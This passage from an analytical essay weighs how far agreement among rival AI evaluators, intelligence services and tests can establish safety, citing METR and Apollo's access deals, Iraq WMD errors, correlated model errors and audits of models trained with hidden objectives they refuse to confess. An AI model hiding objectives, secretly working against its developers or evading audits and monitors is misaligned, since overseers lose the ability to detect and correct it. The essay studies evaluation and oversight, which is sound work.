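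But any company could leave without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove private information from the report, and METR promised to mention such redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it let companies leave silently and contested relatively few redactions because it needed good relations with them. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

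If an evaluator clears only systems in which it finds no serious flaw, letting developers with bad results leave silently doesn't weaken its clearances. But the public never learns of those bad results. Outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left, so they can't treat a company's absence as a warning. Silent exits would weaken clearances too if a developer could leave one evaluator and quietly try another, as the bond issuers did.

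METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not ones that would be hard to stop. A fully captured evaluator would probably not have published that conclusion or listed its own concessions.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, accepted tighter terms for a pilot review inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Reuters reported the results on 22 October. Each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's own computers and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the reviewers have not checked. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.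 If the summary doesn't mention a subject, a reader can't tell whether the reviewers found nothing there, never looked, or had to leave it out.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, partly to protect trade secrets.

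METR has since published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR told readers that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Knowing this, readers can trust the report less, but anyone who suspects both organisations still can't check the redacted evidence.

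### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". The four will look at different things:

- Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
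- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training in which the model improves by trial and reward. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training and look for gaps.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

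Each group studies a different subject, so these are not four endorsements of one claim. If Apollo misses a flaw, METR is unlikely to find it unless it shows up in the training run METR is studying.

Apollo's published terms let OpenAI redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is a decent safeguard, because readers can then treat the refusal as a bad sign.

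In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly is unlikely to go to Apollo.

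OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, and he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and that METR will get less than it had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and a fired employee may have a grievance, which are reasons to discount their tone. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, and the assessors disclosed the other main restrictions in their own announcements.

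OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Its announcement, quoted by ITPro, said the access would let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI has a reasonable case, since no law forced it to let these organisations in, and a company that wanted only approval would probably have avoided METR, which had already published an embarrassing account of OpenAI's agents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four organisations good choices and thinks people should welcome the programme while saying clearly that it falls short of the promise.

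Apollo's dealings with OpenAI show that OpenAI holds the power. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access that employees have. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access. That may have been sensible, since a narrow review can reveal more than none, but an evaluator with other ways to get access to OpenAI could have held out for better terms.

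The table compares what each developer controls.

| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication | Can evaluators point out redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report on four developers | Internal models and private information | Can remove private information or leave silently | Yes |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | Can redact a broad summary | Not independently |
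| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of risk staff | Narrow redactions, no veto | Yes, and can dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, data and staff | Can redact confidential material and must confirm what staff say | Yes, and can explain their effect |

### Would the remedies work?

The best evidence on changing how evaluators are paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less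 likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most.

AI would be a harder case. METR already refuses the companies' money and depends on them mainly for access, which a central fund would do little to change. Random assignment would help more, because developers could no longer choose their reviewers, but it needs a large pool of reviewers. NPR reports that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and METR has had trouble hiring. Gujarat's auditors were also measuring smoke, and a smoke reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about what an AI system might do.

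A firm right to publish would deal with r more directly. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions are that evaluators keep full editorial control, that companies have only a limited time to request redactions, and that funding continues even when a report embarrasses the company. Evaluators must also have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would probably fail. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with a note on whether any redaction affects the conclusions. They also want evaluators to take unresolved problems to the developer's board, and in the worst cases to the government. That would help when the evidence is too dangerous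 to publish, although the public would then have to trust the board or the government instead.

Audit standards mainly make shortfalls visible. SecureBio got four days instead of 20, and we know that was too few only because of AEF-1. Most laypeople will never read such a disclosure, but journalists can report on it, and developers may come to want to avoid the bad press. The standard is voluntary, though, so a developer can choose an evaluator that does not use it.

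Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators. Both still let the developer pick the auditor, as the factories did before the experiment. Researchers who test public models without an invitation need protection from lawsuits instead. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that speakers at a 2024 workshop called for legal "safe harbors" to provide it. A safe harbor would raise r for people who owe the developer nothing, but it would not give them access inside the company.

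Inspectors with a legal right to enter, like those in nuclear power and banking, would depend on the government's goodwill instead of the developer's. That is a problem when the government uses the same systems for its army or police, or wants its own companies to beat their competitors.

Competition law can spare the first cartel member to confess, which saved Daimler about €727 million. A similar rule could spare the first AI company to reveal an agreement between developers to hide flaws. Explicit agreements would then be risky for every member, because any other member might confess. The rule would do much less against rivals who keep quiet without agreeing to, since there would be no meeting or message to reveal.

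## How do shared blind spots defeat the argument?

Opponents can examine a claim honestly, publish everything they find and still all be wrong. Collusion and capture hide a flaw that somebody has found, whereas a shared blind spot stops anyone from finding it. The verifiers may rely on the same data, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1958 when they judged seismic signals from a single American explosion. They may start from the same mistaken assumption or use the same method, like the IAEA inspectors in Iraq before 1991, who all worked from Iraq's own list of nuclear sites. Some flaws may also be undetectable by any existing test. Each of these raises q, the probability that every verifier misses a flaw, and agreement can't multiply the odds of safety by more than 1/q, however many verifiers sign.

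### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, a team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile plants, and no substantial chemical stocks. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), part of the official American inquiry, concluded that the agencies' assessments "were all wrong".

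Other countries had made the same mistake. The commission says other major intelligence services also thought Iraq had such weapons, though it doesn't name them. Even the governments that opposed the war did not claim that Iraq had disarmed. In February 2003 France, Germany and Russia said that suspicions remained, but that nobody had given evidence that Iraq still had the weapons.

The services' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because some of them relied on the same source. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named "Curveball", supplied virtually all the American information about trucks that supposedly served as mobile biological laboratories, and he had made it up. When Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons, he relied mainly on what the CIA had obtained indirectly from Curveball, according to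 the National Security Archive. The commission noted that a stream of daily reports can look like confirmation even when they all come from one person.

Suppose an informant's story is three times as likely if the laboratories exist as if they don't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that they exist, hears the story from three intelligence services, and thinks each has its own informant would multiply 3 by 3 by 3 and become 96% confident. If all three services are repeating the same informant, the story is still only three times as likely if the laboratories exist, and the right figure is 75%.

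American agencies also shared an assumption that Iraq was still hiding weapons. After the 1991 war they had been shocked to learn how much of its nuclear programme Iraq had hidden, and they were determined not to be fooled again. Their suspicion was reasonable, but the commission found that it hardened into a presumption. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. If analysts would have taken either an admission or a denial as a sign of guilt, they could learn nothing from Iraq's answer.

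Some people in the agencies knew of serious doubts about Curveball before Powell's speech, but nobody told him. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the pre-war judgements. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed out that the same report describes two CIA analysts who lost their posts for "causing waves" by questioning Curveball. One of them reported doubts from Iraq only after the invasion, so their removal doesn't explain the original error, though it shows why such errors can last.

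### What could a newspaper reader have seen?

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By the end of February, the team responsible for biological and chemical weapons had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice and nearly always with prompt access, according to its report as published by the New Zealand news site Scoop. IAEA inspectors looking for nuclear work had made 218 inspections, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

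On 7 March the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the agency had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He also said that documents about Iraq buying uranium from Niger, which supported an American and British accusation, were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the other team, was more cautious. He said it was hard to interview Iraqi scientists free of government influence (PBS, 2003), and he wanted months, not weeks or years, to finish the remaining work, according to the United Nations record.

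Readers could not have known about Curveball, but they could have noticed that the only people who had searched inside Iraq had not found the weapons, that the IAEA had disproved one of the accusations, and that much of the remaining evidence was secret. They could also see that France, Germany and Russia had not endorsed the American conclusion. Agreement between intelligence services, which the public hears about second-hand, is much weaker evidence than a public endorsement.

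How much the inspectors' failure to find weapons should have changed a careful reader's mind depends on how likely they were to find any that existed. Suppose he was 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons. If he thought the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them by March 2003, their failure should have lowered his confidence to 82%. If he thought the chance was 80%, his confidence should have fallen to 64%. The inspectors were probably more likely to find a nuclear programme, which needs large plants, than a hidden store of chemicals, so he had good reason to doubt the nuclear claim and less reason to doubt the others. He could also see that more inspections would help to settle the matter.

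### Twenty-seven programs for one job

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes, even when they share no sources. In the 1970s, engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and a computer take the majority's answer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together only once in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the standard test of whether such failures are unrelated.

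Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs from one specification, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. Each had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

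Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such cases, given the programs' individual failure rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. By chance they should have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

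The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. The programmers mostly found the same parts of the job difficult, and the one with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the shared mistakes too.

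About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch a programmer's unusual mistakes but miss the common misconceptions. Something similar could happen with AI. If every developer fixes whatever the standard tests reveal, most of the flaws left in its systems will be ones those tests miss, and a rival who runs the same tests will miss them too.

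Knight and Leveson studied one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. They warned that the result might not extend to other software, and said that using several versions might still help, though by less than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

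Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that very rare failures are independent. If two systems each fail once in a million hours and their failures are independent, they would fail together about once in a trillion hours, which is too long for anyone to observe. A layperson who hears that two companies' safeguards "fail independently" should ask how anyone could know this.

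### When rival chatbots agree

AI models now write code so cheaply that programmers have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of the same program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Likewise, when someone asks two companies' chatbots whether something is safe, a matching answer helps confirm it only if the chatbots make different mistakes.

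*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a smaller company, Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though no public statement connects the two models.

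In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure how much more often models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If two real models with the same accuracy match on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond 82%, because (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is. Goel and colleagues find that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

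They also find that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba rated a small model from the same family 71% correct and a larger model from Meta 67% correct, although the small model had scored 41% and Meta's 51% on questions with known answers. This matters for safety testing because evaluators often use AI models to read the results. Anthropic used Claude to score OpenAI's models in 2025, and METR used OpenAI's models to analyse the Hugging Face break-in. Rival evaluators may overlook the same things if the AI models they use have similar weaknesses.

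Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against three Claude models. GPT-4.1 and the smallest Claude were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would produce. The sample is small, and the excess was not statistically significant for the largest Claude model.

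*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared models acting as judges of Korean customer-support conversations. Two models from different companies agreed with each other almost exactly as often as two from the same company. The study did not measure error, but it suggests that choosing a chatbot from a different company does little to guarantee a different view.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and choose evenly among the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of questions, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as in Kim and colleagues' data. An answer they agree on is then right 91% of the time. That is still better than the 80% from one chatbot, so asking a second is worthwhile.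 But a user who trusts agreed answers as if the chatbots were independent will be wrong more than four times as often as he expects.

### What testing behaviour cannot reveal

Most safety tests observe what a model does. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such tests cannot support some claims that laws and official guidelines now require developers to back with evidence, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within a limit.

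Shared blind spots defeat the argument completely only if testing has no chance of exposing a model's hidden objective. If testing has some chance, a clean result is at least some evidence that there is no hidden objective. But a hidden objective that gets past one company's tests may also get past its rivals' similar tests, so the companies' clean results would be closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

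Researchers can estimate the chance of exposing a hidden objective by planting one and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would reward, including exploiting the graders' mistakes, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

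Seth and Sankarapu cite the experiment as a success for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show which kind of access mattered more. In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly the same access to each other's models as the fourth team had in the experiment. Ten more rivals with that access would probably have had the same blind spot as that team.

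A larger experiment found that inside access doesn't always help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to regulating AI, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the model. The best of the 12 other set-ups raised this to 58.0%, using a second AI model to write many different openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. Tools that looked inside the models helped with some of them, but did worse overall than the best outside tools. One that tried to push the model's internal state towards honesty cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

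If an auditor has a 35.5% chance of finding a hidden behaviour, its clean report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the chance is 58%, the ratio is 2.4. Starting from even odds, these reports would raise a layperson's confidence that the model has no hidden behaviour to 61% and 70%. Skilled people with more time would probably do better than this agent, which ran on a fairly small model. But the rates also varied widely with how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of its runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It helped little with models that had learned from example conversations, especially after the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden objective would resemble.

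### When does agreement reflect knowledge?

The philosopher Boaz Miller has asked when a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), he argues that this is likely when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Luck, a shared bias and a wish to present a united front are other possible explanations. He gives three conditions for ruling them out:

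- "Social calibration" means that the parties accept the same standards of evidence, formal methods and basic picture of what they are studying, so that they really agree on the same thing.
- "Apparent consilience of evidence" means that several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- "Social diversity" means that the people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

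Miller thinks that Goldman's test of whether people formed their views at least partly independently is only a stand-in for the second condition. If two people who have never met reach the same belief in exactly the same way, the second person's belief adds no evidence to the first's. They need to have used different methods, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

His conditions also cover cases where unrelated biases push people in the same direction, which a test for independence would miss. For about thirty years doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, although bacteria are usually responsible. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies were selling patented antacids that patients took for years. These factors were independent of one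 another, but all of them favored the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

Miller argues that varied evidence is not enough without social diversity. He imagines many kinds of studies agreeing that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. If we then learn that tobacco companies paid for all of them, the evidence is still varied, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement.

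The case against Iraq failed Miller's second condition, because much of it came from one informant and analysts explained away the contrary evidence. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models partly met the condition, because the two companies used different tests, but all the tests examined the models' behaviour from outside.

The first two conditions can conflict when applied to AI. Two governments need common definitions and standards before anyone can tell whether they agree that a system is safe. But if they also adopt the same tests, as they might after exchanging best practices, they will share those tests' blind spots. They would do better to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious flaw and let each side look for flaws in its own way.

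### A different method or another verifier?

A weak tester with a different method can add more evidence than a strong tester with the usual one. In the earlier example with q at 0.1, adding a third rival as good as the first two raised the likelihood ratio of their agreement only from 9.2 to 9.9. Suppose the third tester instead exposes only 40% of serious flaws, but uses a method whose misses are unrelated to those of the others. The chance that an unsafe system gets past all three is then 0.109 × 0.6, or 0.065, and the ratio rises to 15.3. This tester would raise the ratio more than the skilled rival even if it exposed only 8% of serious flaws.

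*AuditBench* gives some support to this. Sheshadri and colleagues compared two agents, one that could only converse with the models and one that could also read the output of an automated testing tool called Petri. Overall, the agent with Petri did slightly worse. But when the hidden behaviour was giving in to users too easily, it succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 for the conversation-only agent. When the behaviour concerned animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, against 60 for the conversation-only agent.

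Suppose a system is equally likely to have either of these two behaviours, and the runs are independent. Two runs of the conversing agent would find the behaviour 73% of the time on average, while one run of each agent would find it 85% of the time. The gain would usually be smaller, because the agents differed greatly on these two behaviours.

Using different methods therefore probably reduces q more than adding verifiers does. An extra verifier helps most when the existing ones are poor or might hide what they find, because the main risk is then that they miss or conceal a flaw somebody could have exposed. Once there are two or three good, honest verifiers, the next should examine something else, such as the training data, the model's internal workings, or records of how the system behaves in real use.

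Combining current methods doesn't help with a flaw that all of them would miss, so q can't fall to zero. Combining them also helps less if they share a hidden component. One team might study a model's internal workings while another searches its training data, but if both use the same AI model to sort the results, both inherit that AI model's blind spots.

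## Can laypeople recognise real agreement between opponents?

Agreement between opponents can inform the public only if people weigh it roughly correctly. They should give extra weight to a party that speaks against its own interest, and little extra weight to parties that repeat each other. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people do this, mostly on subjects such as health care and farming. People usually do trust a speaker more when he goes against his own interest, but they often treat repetitions of one source as separate evidence.

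### Speakers who go against their own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams compared how persuasive a criminal and a prosecutor were. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly.

In a 1978 study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. Those told that his audience was pro-business found him more sincere and persuasive than those told that he was addressing environmentalists. Eagly and her colleagues explained this by separating two suspicions that a listener may have. The speaker's background may have distorted his view of the facts ("knowledge bias"), or he may be unwilling to say what he knows ("reporting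 bias"). These correspond roughly to a low detection probability and a low reporting probability. A politician who defies his audience removes the suspicion that he is flattering it, but he may still be wrong about the environment. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook similarly says that people may discount an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers.

The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested corrections to a real rumour, that Barack Obama's 2010 health-care law would set up "death panels" to rule on the care of old people. According to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, he randomly assigned 1,701 Americans to different groups. Some saw no article, some read only the rumour, and others read the rumour with a correction based on statements from doctors' and pensioners' associations. Two more groups read that correction with an added quotation from either a Republican or a Democratic politician.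 Among attentive respondents, MIT News reports, 57% rejected the rumour at first. The figure was 60% with the non-partisan correction, 60% with the Democrat's quotation and 69% with the Republican's.

The effect was modest. The gap between the two politicians' corrections could have been chance, and among all respondents, including those who had skimmed the article, the three corrections worked about equally well. When Berinsky questioned 699 people again a week later, the Republican's correction still worked best, but the differences between the groups could have been chance too. The Republican had also helped to draft the part of the law that the rumour was about, so he was defending his own work as well as contradicting his party.

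Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether the source of a correction affects how well it works. Their post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018) describes a pilot with 970 people and a main experiment with 1,338. Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician cast doubt on climate science. Some also read a correction, which the researchers attributed to climate scientists, Democrats or Republicans. The scientists' correction made people moderately more likely to accept that there is a scientific consensus. The Republicans' correction worked better, especially at persuading people that climate change is serious, where its effect was up to 15% larger than the scientists'.

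UConn's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* quotes the researchers' suggestion that Republicans' statements on climate change persuade people because making them could hurt the speaker. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. Republicans' loyalty to their own party can't fully explain the effect, because Democrats also moved further when the correction came from a Republican, and the same was true in Berinsky's experiment.

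Edward Glaeser, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, use the term "surprising validators" for people who speak against the usual view of their own camp. They argue that balanced information can push two camps further apart, because each accepts what suits it and dismisses the rest as propaganda. People find it harder to dismiss a view when it comes from someone in their own camp.

However, these experiments measured how much people believed a concession, and the corrections in the two political studies were true, so they don't show that people can tell a well-founded concession from a mistaken one. Suppose a party has 200 legislators, and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking ranks on a claim whether or not it is true. There is an 87% chance that at least one will, and the other side can then publicise that legislator's statement. A party's official statement is therefore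 much better evidence than a statement by one of its members, and a rival laboratory's verdict is better evidence than a former employee's.

The participants also knew at once whose side each speaker was on. Most people could work out that China had nothing to gain by saying the water from Fukushima was safe, but few could say whether METR or Redwood Research would gain or lose by saying an AI system is safe.

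### One source, several voices

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 Americans invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Another read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, each citing a different expert. A third read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve. Compared with the balanced pair of articles, four optimistic experts raised the average rating by 15 points and one optimistic expert cited four times raised it by 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

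Inattention doesn't explain this, because participants were good at recalling which experts they had read about. The result was similar when the articles were student essays, and when people had to identify the sources before giving their rating. In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources were more believable than articles citing the same one. Even among them, four experts had no statistically significant advantage over one, though with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

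People were much better at telling several sources from one repeated source when the articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a local school. Four articles quoting four students raised belief by 23 points, while four articles quoting one student raised it by only 4. Anyone can see a bear, so readers understood that the articles quoting one student gave them only one witness. The claim that an AI system is safe is closer to the economic forecast, because readers can't easily picture what another expert would have seen.

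Part of the mistake may be reasonable. If four journalists all choose to quote the same economist, he may be a good one, so their choices can add evidence, as Coady's follower can by choosing well whom to follow. Readers may also have assumed that four economists would all use the same official figures, in which case four would provide little more evidence than one.

Later experiments show people doing somewhat better. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) reports that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues tested longer repetition in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*. They showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, beginning with one for and one against, then adding nine more on one side in batches of three. After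 the first batch, confidence had risen by a similar amount whether the posts cited new experts or the same one each time. After that, it kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who kept seeing the same one. They found this with 132 people when the posts supported the crops, and again with 146 when the posts opposed them.

People also differ in how much they value independent agreement. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims from mock posts. Nearly all of them moved towards the consensus, but most did not care whether its members had reached it independently. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23%, or about 18 people, consistently preferred an independent consensus. So when rival laboratories publish verdicts that rest on the same test, perhaps one reader in four will give them less weight without help. A report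 that says "all three companies used the same test" would help the others, especially if it explains what the test could have missed.

AI models that share blind spots pose the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes a method that automatically gives less weight to agreement among AI judges with correlated errors, but someone comparing chatbots at home can see only that they agree.

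### Opponents who confirmed the result

In real disputes, people hear about a surprising validator over months, from sources who have their own views of him. In two American cases, a hostile reviewer examined a disputed result and confirmed it, but his side's opinion mostly stayed the same.

In November 2020 Joe Biden beat Donald Trump by 45,109 votes in Maricopa County, which has more than half of Arizona's voters. The Republicans who controlled the Arizona Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida security company, to recount about 2.1 million paper ballots by hand. The company had little experience with elections, and its chief executive had shared claims that the election was stolen. Trump's allies paid more than $5 million, most of the cost. In September 2021 Cyber Ninjas reported that Biden's lead was 360 votes larger than the official count showed.

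Election specialists had criticised the company's methods throughout, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But a reviewer with this much motive would hardly have missed or kept quiet about 45,000 votes that machines had given to the wrong man. A layperson could work this out from the newspapers, and could also see that the finding concerned only the count. The same report listed tens of thousands of ballots as questionable, for instance because the voter might have moved house. County officials, most of them Republicans, replied that there were ordinary explanations.

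The day after the report came out, Trump told a rally in Georgia that the review had shown he won. National polls continued to find that roughly two-thirds of Republicans thought the election had been stolen. These polls are a crude measure because they don't show who had heard about the recount, and they miss people who became less certain without changing sides. Someone who is 95% sure of fraud should drop to 79% after a recount result that is five times as likely without fraud as with it, but a poll would still count him as believing the election was stolen.

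Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought critics of the world's temperature records had a point. Cities warm up as they grow, many weather stations were badly placed, and scientists had chosen which stations to use. In 2010 he formed the Berkeley Earth team to reanalyse the records with different statistics and many more stations. Its donors included a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil and who had funded much opposition to climate policy. In October 2011 the team reported that the land had warmed by about 1°C since the 1950s, much as American and British government scientists had said. The next year Muller wrote that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

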